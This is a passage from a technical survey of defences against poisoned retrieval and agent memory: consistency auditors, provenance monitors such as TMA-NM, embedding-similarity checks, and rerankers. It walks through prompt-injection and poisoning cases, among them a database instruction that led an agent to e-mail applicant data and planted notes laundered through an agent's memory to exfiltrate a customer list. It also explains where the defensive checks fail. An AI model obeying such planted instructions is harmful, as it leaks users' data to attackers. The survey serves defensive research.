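where S is the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with it, and I measures how much the answer changes without it. It rejects any claim with R above 0.65. In the travel-refund example, no other document supports the facilities rule, so S is 0 and the Auditor rejects the rule if its influence is above 0.65. One of the two other claims agrees with the finance rule, so S is 0.5. If I runs from 0 to 1, the finance rule's risk can't exceed 0.5, so the Auditor keeps it.

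Across five benchmarks, Cordon-MAS cut average attack success from 27.5% to 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG. It needs three or four model calls per question and costs 2.8 times as much as ordinary RAG. When there was no attack, it answered only 60% of questions and refused the rest. The answers it gave were more accurate than the undefended system's, but because of the refusals it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system. It did worst on HotpotQA, where it answered 40% of questions, because the Extractor processes documents separately and loses the links between them.

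Yu and colleagues argue that isolation is necessary because a model can notice a contradiction and still act on the false claim. When they told a model to look for contradictions, it endorsed the attacker's claim on 24% of questions, down from 34%. They also report that it said "I don't know" on 82% of the poisoned questions. These two rates add up to more than 100%, so either some responses counted as both or the figures come from different samples.

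Isolation does rule out any attack that depends on the generator reading persuasive text, as Mohanty and colleagues point out. But another experiment suggests that most of the protection comes from comparing claims. Removing the Auditor raised attack success from 6% to 41%, even though the Synthesizer still never saw a raw document. Extraction removes a passage's rhetoric but keeps injected claims such as "the facilities office approves travel refunds."

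Cordon-MAS is therefore still largely a semantic consistency check. When several planted documents supported the same false claim, 63.3% of the attacks got through. Yu and colleagues conclude that the Auditor needs evidence from outside the retrieved text, such as provenance or the authority of the source.

### How a text loses its origin

Labels work only while they stay attached to the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their original programs. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its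 user and sent the e-mail.

The example shows that a system of secure agents can still be insecure, but such leaks were rare on a broader benchmark. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% when the agents also passed untrusted data through a separate channel.

An agent's memory creates the same problem over time. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls the loss of an untrusted origin laundering and describes three ways it can happen:

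- The agent summarises an untrusted page in its own words, and the note then looks like the agent's own work.
- A trusted tool receives the attacker's text and returns it, so the text seems to come from the tool.
- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, and the agreement looks like independent confirmation.

In Louck's example, a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the instruction in a note. Weeks later, a user asks about backups, and the agent finds the note and sends the list. The only text available to a check at that point is a note that the agent wrote itself.

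### The rule in TMA-NM

Louck's defence, TMA-NM, relies on a monitor outside the language model. When the agent saves a memory, the monitor records the channel the information came from. Memories from the user or a trusted tool may drive the agent's actions, its own notes may only inform it, and external text may not drive actions.

The agent can't raise this authority by rewriting the text. A note based on a web page stays untrusted, and so does a tool's output if untrusted data went into the call. Before a consequential action, the monitor looks at the value that matters most, such as the account number for a payment. If an untrusted memory suggested that value, the action needs one of two things:

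- confirmation of the value from at least two independent trusted sources, or
- a fresh approval from the user for that specific action.

For example, an internal register and a bank's confirmation service could together approve an account number that the agent first saw on a web page. Two services from the same vendor wouldn't count as independent. A user's approval works once and covers only one exact tool, value and amount, so an attacker can't change the payee afterwards. The monitor also keeps a log that reveals later tampering.

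### What the three theorems prove

Louck wrote a simplified model of an agent that saves, retrieves and acts on memories, and used a program to check every state it could reach. A state is unsafe if an untrusted memory has caused a consequential action without the required confirmation or approval. The theorems say the following about this model:

1. A gate that relies on a memory's content, or on a record of its sources that rewriting can erase, allows an unsafe state. The attacker's text enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the gate lets it act.
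2. Without a record of origin from the time of writing, an unsafe state is possible.
3. TMA-NM's rule prevents unsafe states in all 3,270 states that the model can reach.

The idea behind the first theorem doesn't depend on the details of the model. Suppose a genuine finance page and a planted page each lead an agent to save the same note about where to send refunds. A check that reads only the note must allow it in both cases or block it in both, so it can't be both safe and useful. Comparing the note with other memories doesn't solve the problem if the attacker could have planted those too.

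This is the strongest argument against relying on semantic consistency for security, but it shows only that a consistency check can't guarantee security. Planted notes may still often differ from honest ones in ways a check can detect. The theorem also can't apply to a gate that blocks everything, because that gate is safe, though useless.

The model is also small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. Louck extends the third theorem by having the program check that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one, then argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions.

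More importantly, all the proofs assume that the monitor labels each memory correctly when it is written. If an administrator marks a folder as trusted without noticing that contractors can edit it, the proofs don't cover what the contractors write.

### The benchmark and its baselines

Louck compared five kinds of defence using eight language models from six vendors. The attack columns show how often the attacker's action went through, and the last column shows how often the defence allowed legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

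| Defence | Direct attacks | Laundered attacks | Legitimate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Record of derivation | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TMA-NM's perfect score follows almost directly from its rule. The monitor correctly labelled the attacks as untrusted, and the attacker had no trusted sources to confirm them, so the rule had to block them. The benchmark is good evidence that the software applies the rule, but it provides little evidence about how often labels would be wrong in practice.

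Louck tested a simple rule in place of CaMeL and FIDES themselves. The rule assumes all stored memory is clean, so it gave the same results as no defence. An operator could instead set FIDES to label everything read from memory as untrusted, which would block many of these attacks but also many legitimate actions.

The 68% for content checks is also a poor estimate of what a good one can do, because the check tested allowed an action if any supporting memory looked harmless or if two memories agreed. In a separate test with three models, Louck had a language model rate each memory for signs of malice and tried different cutoffs. At the strictest cutoff that still allowed every legitimate action, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded. A stricter cutoff reduced this to 3.7% but blocked two thirds of legitimate actions. These results were better than those in the main table, but still didn't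 match the origin rule.

Two further tests are more informative about real use. Louck ran TMA-NM with Mem0, a memory framework that rewrites text before storing it. The attack success rate fell from 50% to 0%, and the agent still completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without the defence. In the other test, the attacker took over trusted sources. One compromised source wasn't enough, but the attack succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones.

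Louck wrote this preprint alone, so the model, the benchmark and the versions of the rival defences all come from one person. Louck also doesn't measure how often two independent sources would be available for everyday actions. Without two such sources, the user has to approve the action, and people who see many approval requests may stop reading them carefully.

TMA-NM also doesn't try to prevent biased answers, which Louck reports remained common under every defence tested. It could stop a planted note from making an agent send an employee's bank details to the facilities office, but it wouldn't stop the note from making the agent tell the employee that this office approves refunds.

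### Closed folders and open web pages

Provenance is enough to handle the travel-refund question if only the finance office can write to the policy folder and the assistant answers only from that folder. A false rule on an editable page then has no effect, however closely it matches the question. Provenance also helps when a correct new memo contradicts four outdated handbook pages. If only the memo comes from the finance office, the assistant can follow it even though it is outnumbered.

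The folder can still contain wrong information. Someone in finance may leave last year's rule in place, or an attacker may use a finance employee's stolen password to add a false one. In both cases the label still correctly identifies the channel the text came through.

Provenance helps much less if the employee asks about an airline's refund policy and the assistant finds five travel blogs. All of them are untrusted, so the rule can stop the assistant from making a payment based on them, but it gives the assistant no reason to believe one blog over another. The operator could rank websites by reputation or have the assistant use only the airline's own site. If neither is possible, the assistant has to refuse to answer or go back to comparing the pages' content.

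## Does embedding similarity track meaning?

The least compute-intensive way to compare the content of several pages is to embed them and compute the cosine similarity between them. Many of the checks described so far use this calculation, as do software frameworks that decide whether two texts are duplicates or whether an answer is correct. Designers of these checks often assume that texts with a high cosine say the same thing. Critics reply that a high cosine mostly reflects a shared topic and shared wording. If they are right, a false rule written in the handbook's vocabulary can have a higher cosine with the true rule than an accurate paraphrase does.

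### Why a reversal keeps the wording

Suppose the handbook says, "The finance office approves travel refunds." Changing one word makes the rule false: "The facilities office approves travel refunds." A paraphrase that keeps the rule intact might read, "Finance signs off on reimbursements for trips." Jaccard overlap measures shared wording by dividing the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words across the two. The false rule shares five of seven words with the original, an overlap of 0.71, while the paraphrase shares one of twelve, an overlap of 0.08.

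Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, argues that this pattern is common because people usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's test texts, the average overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A score that tracks wording will therefore rate the reversals as more similar to the original than the restatements.

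The same pattern can distort a test of embeddings. When Frias compared closely worded reversals with freely worded restatements, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, meaning every reversal was closer to the original than any restatement was. But the reversals also shared much more wording with the original, so the test can't separate the effect of shared wording from a failure to represent negation.

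### The two-by-two test

Frias separated them by writing four variants of each original statement. The examples below are invented to fit the refund rule.

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | The finance office approves refunds for travel | Finance signs off on reimbursements for trips |
| Opposite decision | The finance office rejects travel refunds | Nobody in accounting may authorise money back for trips |

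Frias ran nine encoder configurations, built from seven models, on all 80 pairs. The pairs came from ten originals for each of two tasks. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses were the same, and the other was to tell whether a constraint had survived a rewrite.

Every configuration separated close from distant wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. With wording held constant, the AUROC for separating same from opposite decisions ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The configuration from the production system Frias audited was near chance, at 0.535 on one task and 0.44 on the other.

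The best encoders did better on the most important comparison, between a reversal and a paraphrase that each have a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, scored 0.90 on the first task and around 0.80 on the second. Their embeddings therefore contain some information about whether a decision has changed, but in ordinary text, differences in wording tend to obscure it.

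This confusion misled Frias too. An early comparison suggested that reversals moved embeddings less than restatements in all 180 cases, but the restatements had changed far more words. In the balanced test, reversals moved embeddings more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

### A guard that passed everything

The production system uses a "drift guard" to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. It flags a rewrite if the cosine similarity between the two falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it flagged none of them. One rewrite changed an order to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an order to administer it, but still had a cosine similarity of 0.9608 to the original.

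The cutoff was part of the problem, because all 56 harmful rewrites had a cosine of at least 0.832, too high to trigger an alarm. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites. But a better cutoff would barely have helped. Even when Frias chose the cutoff using the test data, the guard's balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

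On two sets of rewrites, the scores were close to chance for negated instructions (AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.44) but far below chance when "must" became "should" (0.00 and 0.125) or when a quantity changed (0.16 and 0.07). An AUROC below 0.5 means that harmful rewrites tended to score as more faithful than the faithful ones. A planted passage that raises the spending limit in a staff manual from $500 to $5,000 would be an example of a quantity change.

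Frias also tested five cutoffs from other software, all between 0.30 and 0.95, with the nine configurations and two tasks. Across the 90 results, balanced accuracy was never above 0.700, and the median was 0.525. No single cutoff can work well because the best one depends on how much wording the texts share. For a typical encoder and task, the best cutoff differed by 0.26 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording.

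LangChain's redundancy filter, one of the tested components, drops retrieved passages that seem to repeat others, with a default similarity cutoff of 0.95. In 20% to 90% of Frias's cases, depending on the encoder, it dropped the document that disagreed. If such a filter kept the false facilities rule and dropped the true finance rule as a duplicate, a later check for contradictions could not detect the conflict.

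### Three repairs that didn't carry over

Frias tried three repairs on two sets of rewrites. The second set was written in a separate session without access to the first set or the code. In the table, 0.5 is chance level.

| Repair | First set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Use an encoder that did well in the audit | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Judge by word overlap as well as cosine | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace cosine with an NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

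Adjusting for word overlap appeared to work on the first set but failed on the second, because the link between wording and meaning differed between them. Faithful rewrites had word overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second.

The NLI result is a reason for caution about replacing similarity with contradiction detection, but it is imprecise. The held-out set had only 30 harmful and 10 faithful rewrites, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the NLI model could be useless or moderately useful on such texts.

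The rest of the audit also used small samples, with only ten pairs per task in each of the four categories. One person labelled the pairs, and one language model generated the texts. Frias is the sole author, and the reviewers who challenged the main claims were AI agents, not independent people. The audit compared short instructions with an original, whereas a retrieval check usually compares long passages with a question or with each other. The audit clearly shows that this kind of failure happens, but it can't establish how often in document stores.

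### Negation in search

Retrieval benchmarks provide evidence from longer texts. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of documents that are nearly identical except for a negation. In one pair, both passages describe how steel replaced nickel in coins, but one says this happened everywhere except the United States and Canada, while the other says it happened there too. For each pair, crowdworkers wrote one question that only the first document answers and one that only the second answers.

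A retriever gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random ranking scores 25%. No retriever that uses a single embedding per text scored above 12%. A retriever can score below chance just by ignoring the negation, because it then prefers the same document for both questions and always fails the pair. Weller and colleagues confirmed that the two documents' embeddings were almost the same.

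Newer encoders have improved on this. In *Reproducing NevIR*, Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) measured 22.6% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 39.0% for GritLM-7B, the best single-embedding model they tested. Models that read the question and documents together did much better. The best cross-encoder scored 65.2%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, scored 77.3% when asked to rank the two documents. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so their lead over embedding models may now be wider. None of the three people who tried a sample of ten pairs made a mistake.

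Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, studied general-purpose encoders on short sentences. In one example with nine encoders, nearly all of them placed a sentence saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity closer to its simple negation than to a paraphrase that people had rated almost identical in meaning. With bge-base, cosine similarity was 0.96 for the negation and 0.88 for the paraphrase.

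That example is worse than average. The encoders put the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time for the sentence pairs that people rated most similar, but only about half the time for pairs rated as roughly equivalent. Cosine similarity still correlated strongly with the human ratings, at about 0.87. Those ratings mainly reflect shared topics and details, so the correlation supports using cosine to judge what a text is about.

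Cao also found a cheap way to bring out the information about negation. For each entry k of an embedding, the method measures how much that entry adds to the cosine between a sentence and its paraphrase, subtracts what it adds to the cosine with the negation, and averages over training examples. If this average is v_k, the entry gets the weight

w_k = e^(a·v_k) / Σⱼ e^(a·vⱼ),

where a controls how strongly the method favours entries that are sensitive to negation. This raised average accuracy on simple negations from 77% to 82%. On a harder benchmark that combines negation with antonyms, 200 training examples were enough to raise it from 59% to 74%. The encoder itself didn't change, so its embeddings must already have contained some of the missing information. However, the tests covered negation only, so they give no reason to expect the weights to catch a changed name or number.

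### What it costs to train for word order and roles

A more direct solution is to retrain the encoder to push reversed statements apart. When van den Elsen and colleagues did this with the NevIR training data, a single-embedding model's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 11% to about 50%. But the model got worse at ordinary search and began to miss exact matches to words in the question. Stopping the training at a point that balanced both goals kept NevIR accuracy at 49% and more than tripled the search score compared with the fully specialised version. The negation training also didn't help single-embedding models on a related benchmark of questions that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips.

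Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, tested a wider range of changes. They trained four encoders on ordinary questions and passages, then trained new copies on the same material plus pairs of sentences that differed in negation, word order, roles or spatial relations. The added pairs made up about a fifth of the enlarged training set. Adding these pairs reduced the average quality of the top ten search results by 8% to 9% on three small encoders and by 40% on a larger one. It also clearly lowered the cosine for negations and spatial changes, but lowered it less for changes of role, such as from "the dog bit the man" to "the man bit the dog".

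Ralev and colleagues explain the loss with a geometric argument that Kang and colleagues developed for models of images and text. An encoder has to place a sentence about a dog biting someone near a blend of the vectors for dogs and biting to keep it close to other texts on those subjects. Adding vectors gives the same result in any order, so a pure blend can't record who bit whom. Encoding that difference leaves less room for grouping texts by topic. Real encoders do process word order, so the argument explains why a loss might occur but doesn't prove that it must be large.

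The training method may have made the loss worse. The added examples trained the encoder to keep an exact copy of a text close to the original and push a changed version away. An encoder can learn to do this by becoming sensitive to any change of wording, including a harmless paraphrase. Training also lasted only about four minutes per configuration. Using paraphrases as the texts to keep close might reduce the loss, but Ralev and colleagues didn't test this.

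One proposal is to use embeddings to find candidates and a separate model to verify them. The verifiers tested compare the two texts token by token. MaxSim, a common method, finds the best match in the second text for each token in the first and averages the scores. MaxSim improved search rankings but gave reversed sentences almost the same score as identical ones, because nearly every word still had a match. A small neural network that could also use the positions of the matches told the two apart. But it was trained on the same kinds of artificial changes it was tested on, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle a planted document.

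### Which passages can appear together

Representing each passage as a single list of numbers limits which passages can be retrieved together, however well the encoder is trained. If each embedding had only two numbers and a length of 1, every passage would be a point on a circle. With four passages at twelve, three, six and nine o'clock, the two closest to any question would always be neighbours, so a search for the top two could never return twelve and six together, or three and nine together. A third number would remove this limit for four passages, because four points on a sphere can be placed so that each pair is the closest pair to some question.

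Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Let n be the number of documents, d the number of entries in each embedding and k the number of documents to retrieve. Suppose every possible set of k documents is the right answer to some question, and the documents in the set must beat all others by a score gap of at least 2γ. Then

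d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof works by packing. Two questions that retrieve different sets with a clear gap must themselves be at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere.

With a million documents and a score gap of 0.2, the bound is 52 entries for sets of 10 documents, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. For sets of five in the NQ store of 2.7 million passages, the bound is only 29, far below Contriever's 768 entries. The required gap is also large, since the false rule in the travel-refund example scores only 0.06 higher than the true one. With a gap of 0.02, the bound for sets of 100 would fall from 425 to 221.

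Embeddings need more entries than the bound suggests. Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the right answers, without any text to encode, and still needed more than 18 entries to make every pair among 100 documents retrievable, compared with a bound of 4. Extrapolating from small tests like this one, they estimate that 768 entries are enough for every pair among about 1.7 million documents, but NQ contains more documents than that.

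They then built a benchmark called LIMIT, which covers every combination of a small set of relevant documents. Its documents and questions are deliberately simple, such as "Jon likes apples" and "Who likes apples?" Even leading encoders did badly, so difficult language can't explain the failure. However, natural questions rarely call for every possible combination of documents.

A contradiction detector can only compare passages the retriever returns, so it can miss a false claim when the passage that would expose it isn't in the same top-k list. The limit imposed by embedding dimension doesn't explain why orders to withhold and to administer a drug have high cosine similarity, since four dimensions would be enough to separate two sentences.

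### When training leaves cosine undetermined

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) that cosine similarity can also be arbitrary in some models. They studied simple linear models of the kind used to recommend products, which learn two sets of embeddings whose dot products predict which users like which items. Some training methods determine these dot products but not the scale of each embedding entry.

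The same thing can happen with questions and passages. For example, two passages with the embeddings (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, and their dot products with a question embedded as (4, 1) are 6 and 2. If we multiply the first entry of every passage embedding by 4 and divide the first entry of every question embedding by 4, the passages become (4, 2) and (4, −2), and the question becomes (1, 1). The dot products are still 6 and 2, so the search results are identical, but the cosine between the passages is now +0.6.

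Similarity between text embeddings can still be meaningful. Nearly all leading retrievers scale their embeddings to length 1, and training on those scaled embeddings rules out this simple trick. But the example shows the risk of using a score for a purpose it wasn't trained for. A retriever mainly learns how close a question should be to its answer, while a search for clusters of planted passages depends on how close passages are to each other. A retriever can return good search results even if the distances between passages aren't meaningful, which could help explain why CleanBase's detection rate varied so much between encoders.

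### Similarity between answers and sources

Developers also use embeddings to check for hallucinations, which here means answers that the retrieved passages don't support. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a score that combined three measures: the cosine between answer and source, an NLI model's support score and the similarity of individual words. Sinha set the cutoff to catch about 95% of hallucinations, then counted the supported answers it wrongly flagged.

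| Test set | Source of the wrong answers | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 biographies | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 88% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% |

The check scored perfectly on Natural Questions because the examples were easy. The hallucinations were answers to different questions, which rarely resemble the source. On HaluEval, the check caught 94.5% of hallucinations but flagged every faithful answer. This implies that the remaining 5.5% of hallucinations matched their sources more closely than any faithful answer did. With the target lowered to 80% of hallucinations, the check still flagged 90% of the faithful answers.

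The 50% figure for WikiBio is much less certain, because about 92% of the 238 biographies contained hallucinations and only about 19 faithful ones were left to calculate it from. Hallucinations had the higher average score in both WikiBio and HaluEval, as the check requires, although Sinha describes the WikiBio scores as reversed compared with HaluEval.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the HaluEval answers instead, it flagged only 7% of the faithful ones, but it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that the embedding-based score would flag about 78% of faithful answers at the same catch rate, so GPT-4o-mini's lower catch rate doesn't explain its advantage. Sinha concludes that all the semantic methods failed, but that is too strong for the combination of two NLI models, which caught 93% of hallucinations and flagged 57% of faithful answers. It would be too unreliable to use alone,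 but it was clearly better than the embeddings, which flagged every answer.

Like Giri and colleagues' factuality score, even a perfect version of this check would approve an answer that repeats a planted claim.

### From similarity to trust

A high cosine similarity between a question and a passage is good evidence that they concern the same subject, but very weak evidence that the passage is true, because an attacker can write a false passage on that subject as easily as an honest writer can write a true one. An operator can still use embeddings to select a few passages from millions and then have a model read them together. NevIR and HaluEval show large gains from this second step.

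A different kind of embedding can at least find contradictions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SPARSECL*, point out that two texts close to a third must also be fairly close to each other, but contradiction doesn't work this way. A rule and its paraphrase both contradict a false version of the rule, but not each other.

Their method looks at how the difference between two embeddings is spread over its entries. A difference of (0.6, 0, 0, 0) and one of (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) have the same length, so for embeddings of length 1 they give the same cosine. The first is concentrated in one entry, and Xu and colleagues train an encoder so that contradictions produce concentrated differences. An ordinary encoder showed no such pattern. For embeddings h₁ and h₂ with d entries, they measure concentration as

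(√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1),

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖·‖₂ is the length. The result is 1 for the first difference above and 0 for the second.

Adding this measure to cosine similarity made contradictions much easier to find. On HotpotQA, the ranking score rose from about 0.60 to more than 0.94 with each of the three retrained encoders. But GPT-4 wrote the contradictions, and some were obvious. For example, one described ice hockey as a non-contact sport played on grass by kicking a leather ball. A single changed name or number could be much harder to detect.

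Xu and colleagues also used the method to clean stores into which they had inserted contradictory passages. It removed most of the inserted text from the top ten results, but it had to start from a passage known to be correct for each fact. Without such a passage, detecting a contradiction between the finance rule and the facilities rule doesn't show which one to delete.

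## Can a relevance check also serve as a trust check?

Many RAG systems already drop irrelevant passages, which score low on similarity to the question. The same cutoff is poorly suited to keeping out planted text, because attackers write that text to score high. Filtering it out by similarity would mean rejecting high-scoring passages instead.

In the travel-refund example, a floor of 0.6 removes only the parking note. No floor can remove the false rule and keep the true one, because the false rule scores 0.88 and the true rule 0.82. Any planted passage that reaches the generator has to outscore the genuine passage it pushes out of the top k, so a floor low enough to keep that genuine passage also keeps the planted one. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) reports a real case in which the planted passage had a raw similarity score of 1.41 and the most relevant genuine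 passage had 1.22.

A ceiling of 0.85 removes the false rule. But suppose the store also contains a genuine FAQ entry: "Who approves travel refunds? The finance office does." Because it repeats the question, it might score 0.93, and the ceiling would remove it too. Adjusting the two limits can't remove the false rule while keeping both genuine passages, because the false rule's score lies between theirs.

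PoisonedRAG's released code starts each planted passage with the targeted question, so the passages resemble FAQ entries. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested how much this repetition matters to RAGuard, the filter that looks for unusual closeness to the question and unusual perplexity. Their version of RAGuard missed 19% of the planted passages. When they deleted the repeated question and changed nothing else, it missed 76%, although the retriever still returned 93% of the passages. RAGuard had mostly been detecting the repeated question, which honest FAQ entries also contain.

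### What irrelevant text does to answers

Designers use a similarity floor because irrelevant text can make answers worse. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which Shi and colleagues (2023) added sentences to maths problems that should not have affected the answers. According to *MUDDLE* (2026), the test showed that irrelevant material easily distracts language models. Yoran and colleagues (2024) used an NLI model to sort passages into relevant and irrelevant, then trained a generator on a mixture of both so that it would cope better with poor retrieval.

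*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu and colleagues, 2024) found that passages on a related subject that lacked the answer made the model's answers worse, while random passages did not, and some improved them. If that result held generally, requiring a minimum similarity score would mostly remove harmless text.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced this two-way split with a scale. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model answers anyway:

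DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

They called a passage a hard distractor if this probability was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. Then they put each kind of distractor in a prompt next to a passage that did contain the answer. The table shows accuracy on NQ for three of the seven models.

| Model | Correct passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
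| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |

A distractor can mislead a model without asserting anything false. One question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the distractor described the song's debut in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The seven models also tended to be distracted by the same passages, so the effect seems to depend more on the passage than on the model.

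Tests from 2026 still find large effects from irrelevant or corrupted context. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), documents without the answer lowered the 80-billion-parameter model's factual scores by 30% to 40% compared with no documents. Training on questions paired with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%. *UTILMEM* (2026) tested memory of past conversations and always supplied the sessions that held the answer. Adding about two similar but unhelpful sessions lowered Qwen3-Max's score by a quarter, while unrelated sessions lowered scores more slowly. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on four types of knowledge-base corruption and reports effects of 10 to 71 percentage points.

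A small share of hard distractors can cause much of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) filled the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, with 128,000 tokens of text. On NQ, accuracy was 87.0% when all the distractors were easy, 72.5% when a tenth were hard and 62.5% when four fifths were hard. A filter that cut the hard share from four fifths to a tenth would therefore recover less than half of the lost accuracy. With only 4,000 tokens of text, accuracy was no different when a tenth of the distractors were hard.

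The effect of irrelevant text also depends on the prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with three true but off-topic passages and a prompt to answer only from the context. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, so the passages caused no wrong answers. With no context and a prompt that let it use its own knowledge, it got 83.7% right.

Even a sentence unrelated to the question can interfere with a model's answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how the model's raw score for "Berlin" changed. A sentence about computers performing simulations lowered the score by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 drop from the false claim that the capital is Munich. The true statement that the capital of France is Paris raised it by 1.8, probably by showing the model what kind of answer to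 give. The false claim is still likely to do more harm in practice because it also offers a competing answer. The tests used five small base models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not carry over to current assistants. Still, it is a reason to keep a minimum relevance score, which would easily remove the sentence about computers.

### Why distractors pass a similarity floor

The passage on who approves travel bookings might have a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the refund question, well above the floor. Amiraz and colleagues found that, among irrelevant passages, the ones retrievers ranked higher were more distracting on average. Raising the floor therefore tends to remove the least distracting irrelevant passages first.

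A check can catch the bookings passage only if it tests whether the text is enough to answer the question. Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The bookings passage is relevant to refunds but insufficient. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, apply the definition to 115 hard examples that people had labelled, and its labels matched theirs 93% of the time. The model also classified the context as insufficient for 55.4% of questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark that comes with its own supporting passages.

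This definition deliberately allows the plausible answer to be wrong, because the right answer isn't known when the check runs, before the system answers. If the retriever returns only the false facilities rule, the context is sufficient. If it returns both rules and nothing that shows which is correct, the context is insufficient because it contradicts itself. A system that requires sufficient context would then refuse to answer, so the attacker would have blocked the correct answer instead of replacing it.

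### Rerankers

The most common upgrade from cosine similarity is reranking with a cross-encoder. The retriever returns a longer list, such as the 20 closest passages, and the software sends the generator only the few that the cross-encoder ranks highest. Because a cross-encoder reads the question and passage together, it can detect that a passage is about bookings and not refunds.

However, when Amiraz and colleagues added a cross-encoder to rerank passages, the irrelevant ones that remained in the top five were more distracting on average. This is probably because a passage has to look very much like an answer to rank highly with both the retriever and the cross-encoder, and such a passage is also more likely to mislead the generator.

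Rerankers offer some protection against planted text. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a small cross-encoder cut the rate at which planted passages reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, and a larger one to 68.4%. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that many existing attacks lose much of their effect in a realistic system, because cutting documents into chunks breaks up the planted material and rerankers prefer passages that answer the question on their own. Planted texts written with chunking and reranking in mind did much better. The false facilities rule would probably get through without being tailored this way, because it is a single sentence that answers the question directly.

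A reranker can also help the attacker if it is a general language model. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested a shopping assistant in which Qwen3-8B both reordered ten products and wrote the recommendations. The attacks added text to a product's description to get it recommended. Reordering the list raised their average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because the added text influenced the reranker as well as the generator. Passing only the top five products to the generator then lowered it by 4.6 points.

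The ordinary retriever in the same study accidentally filtered out some injections. About a fifth of the altered descriptions dropped out of the top ten because the added text made them less similar to the shopper's query. Descriptions containing fixed commands to override the model's task dropped out most often. Only 59% of them stayed in the top ten, compared with 87% or more of those containing text that a language model had refined over several rounds. Similarity ranking can therefore remove some clumsy injections, but only those that weaken the document's match with the query.

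### Corrective RAG and Self-RAG

Corrective RAG adds a grader that can reject the whole set of retrieved documents. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) sets out its steps:

1. A small language model reads the question with each document and gives a relevance score between −1 and 1.
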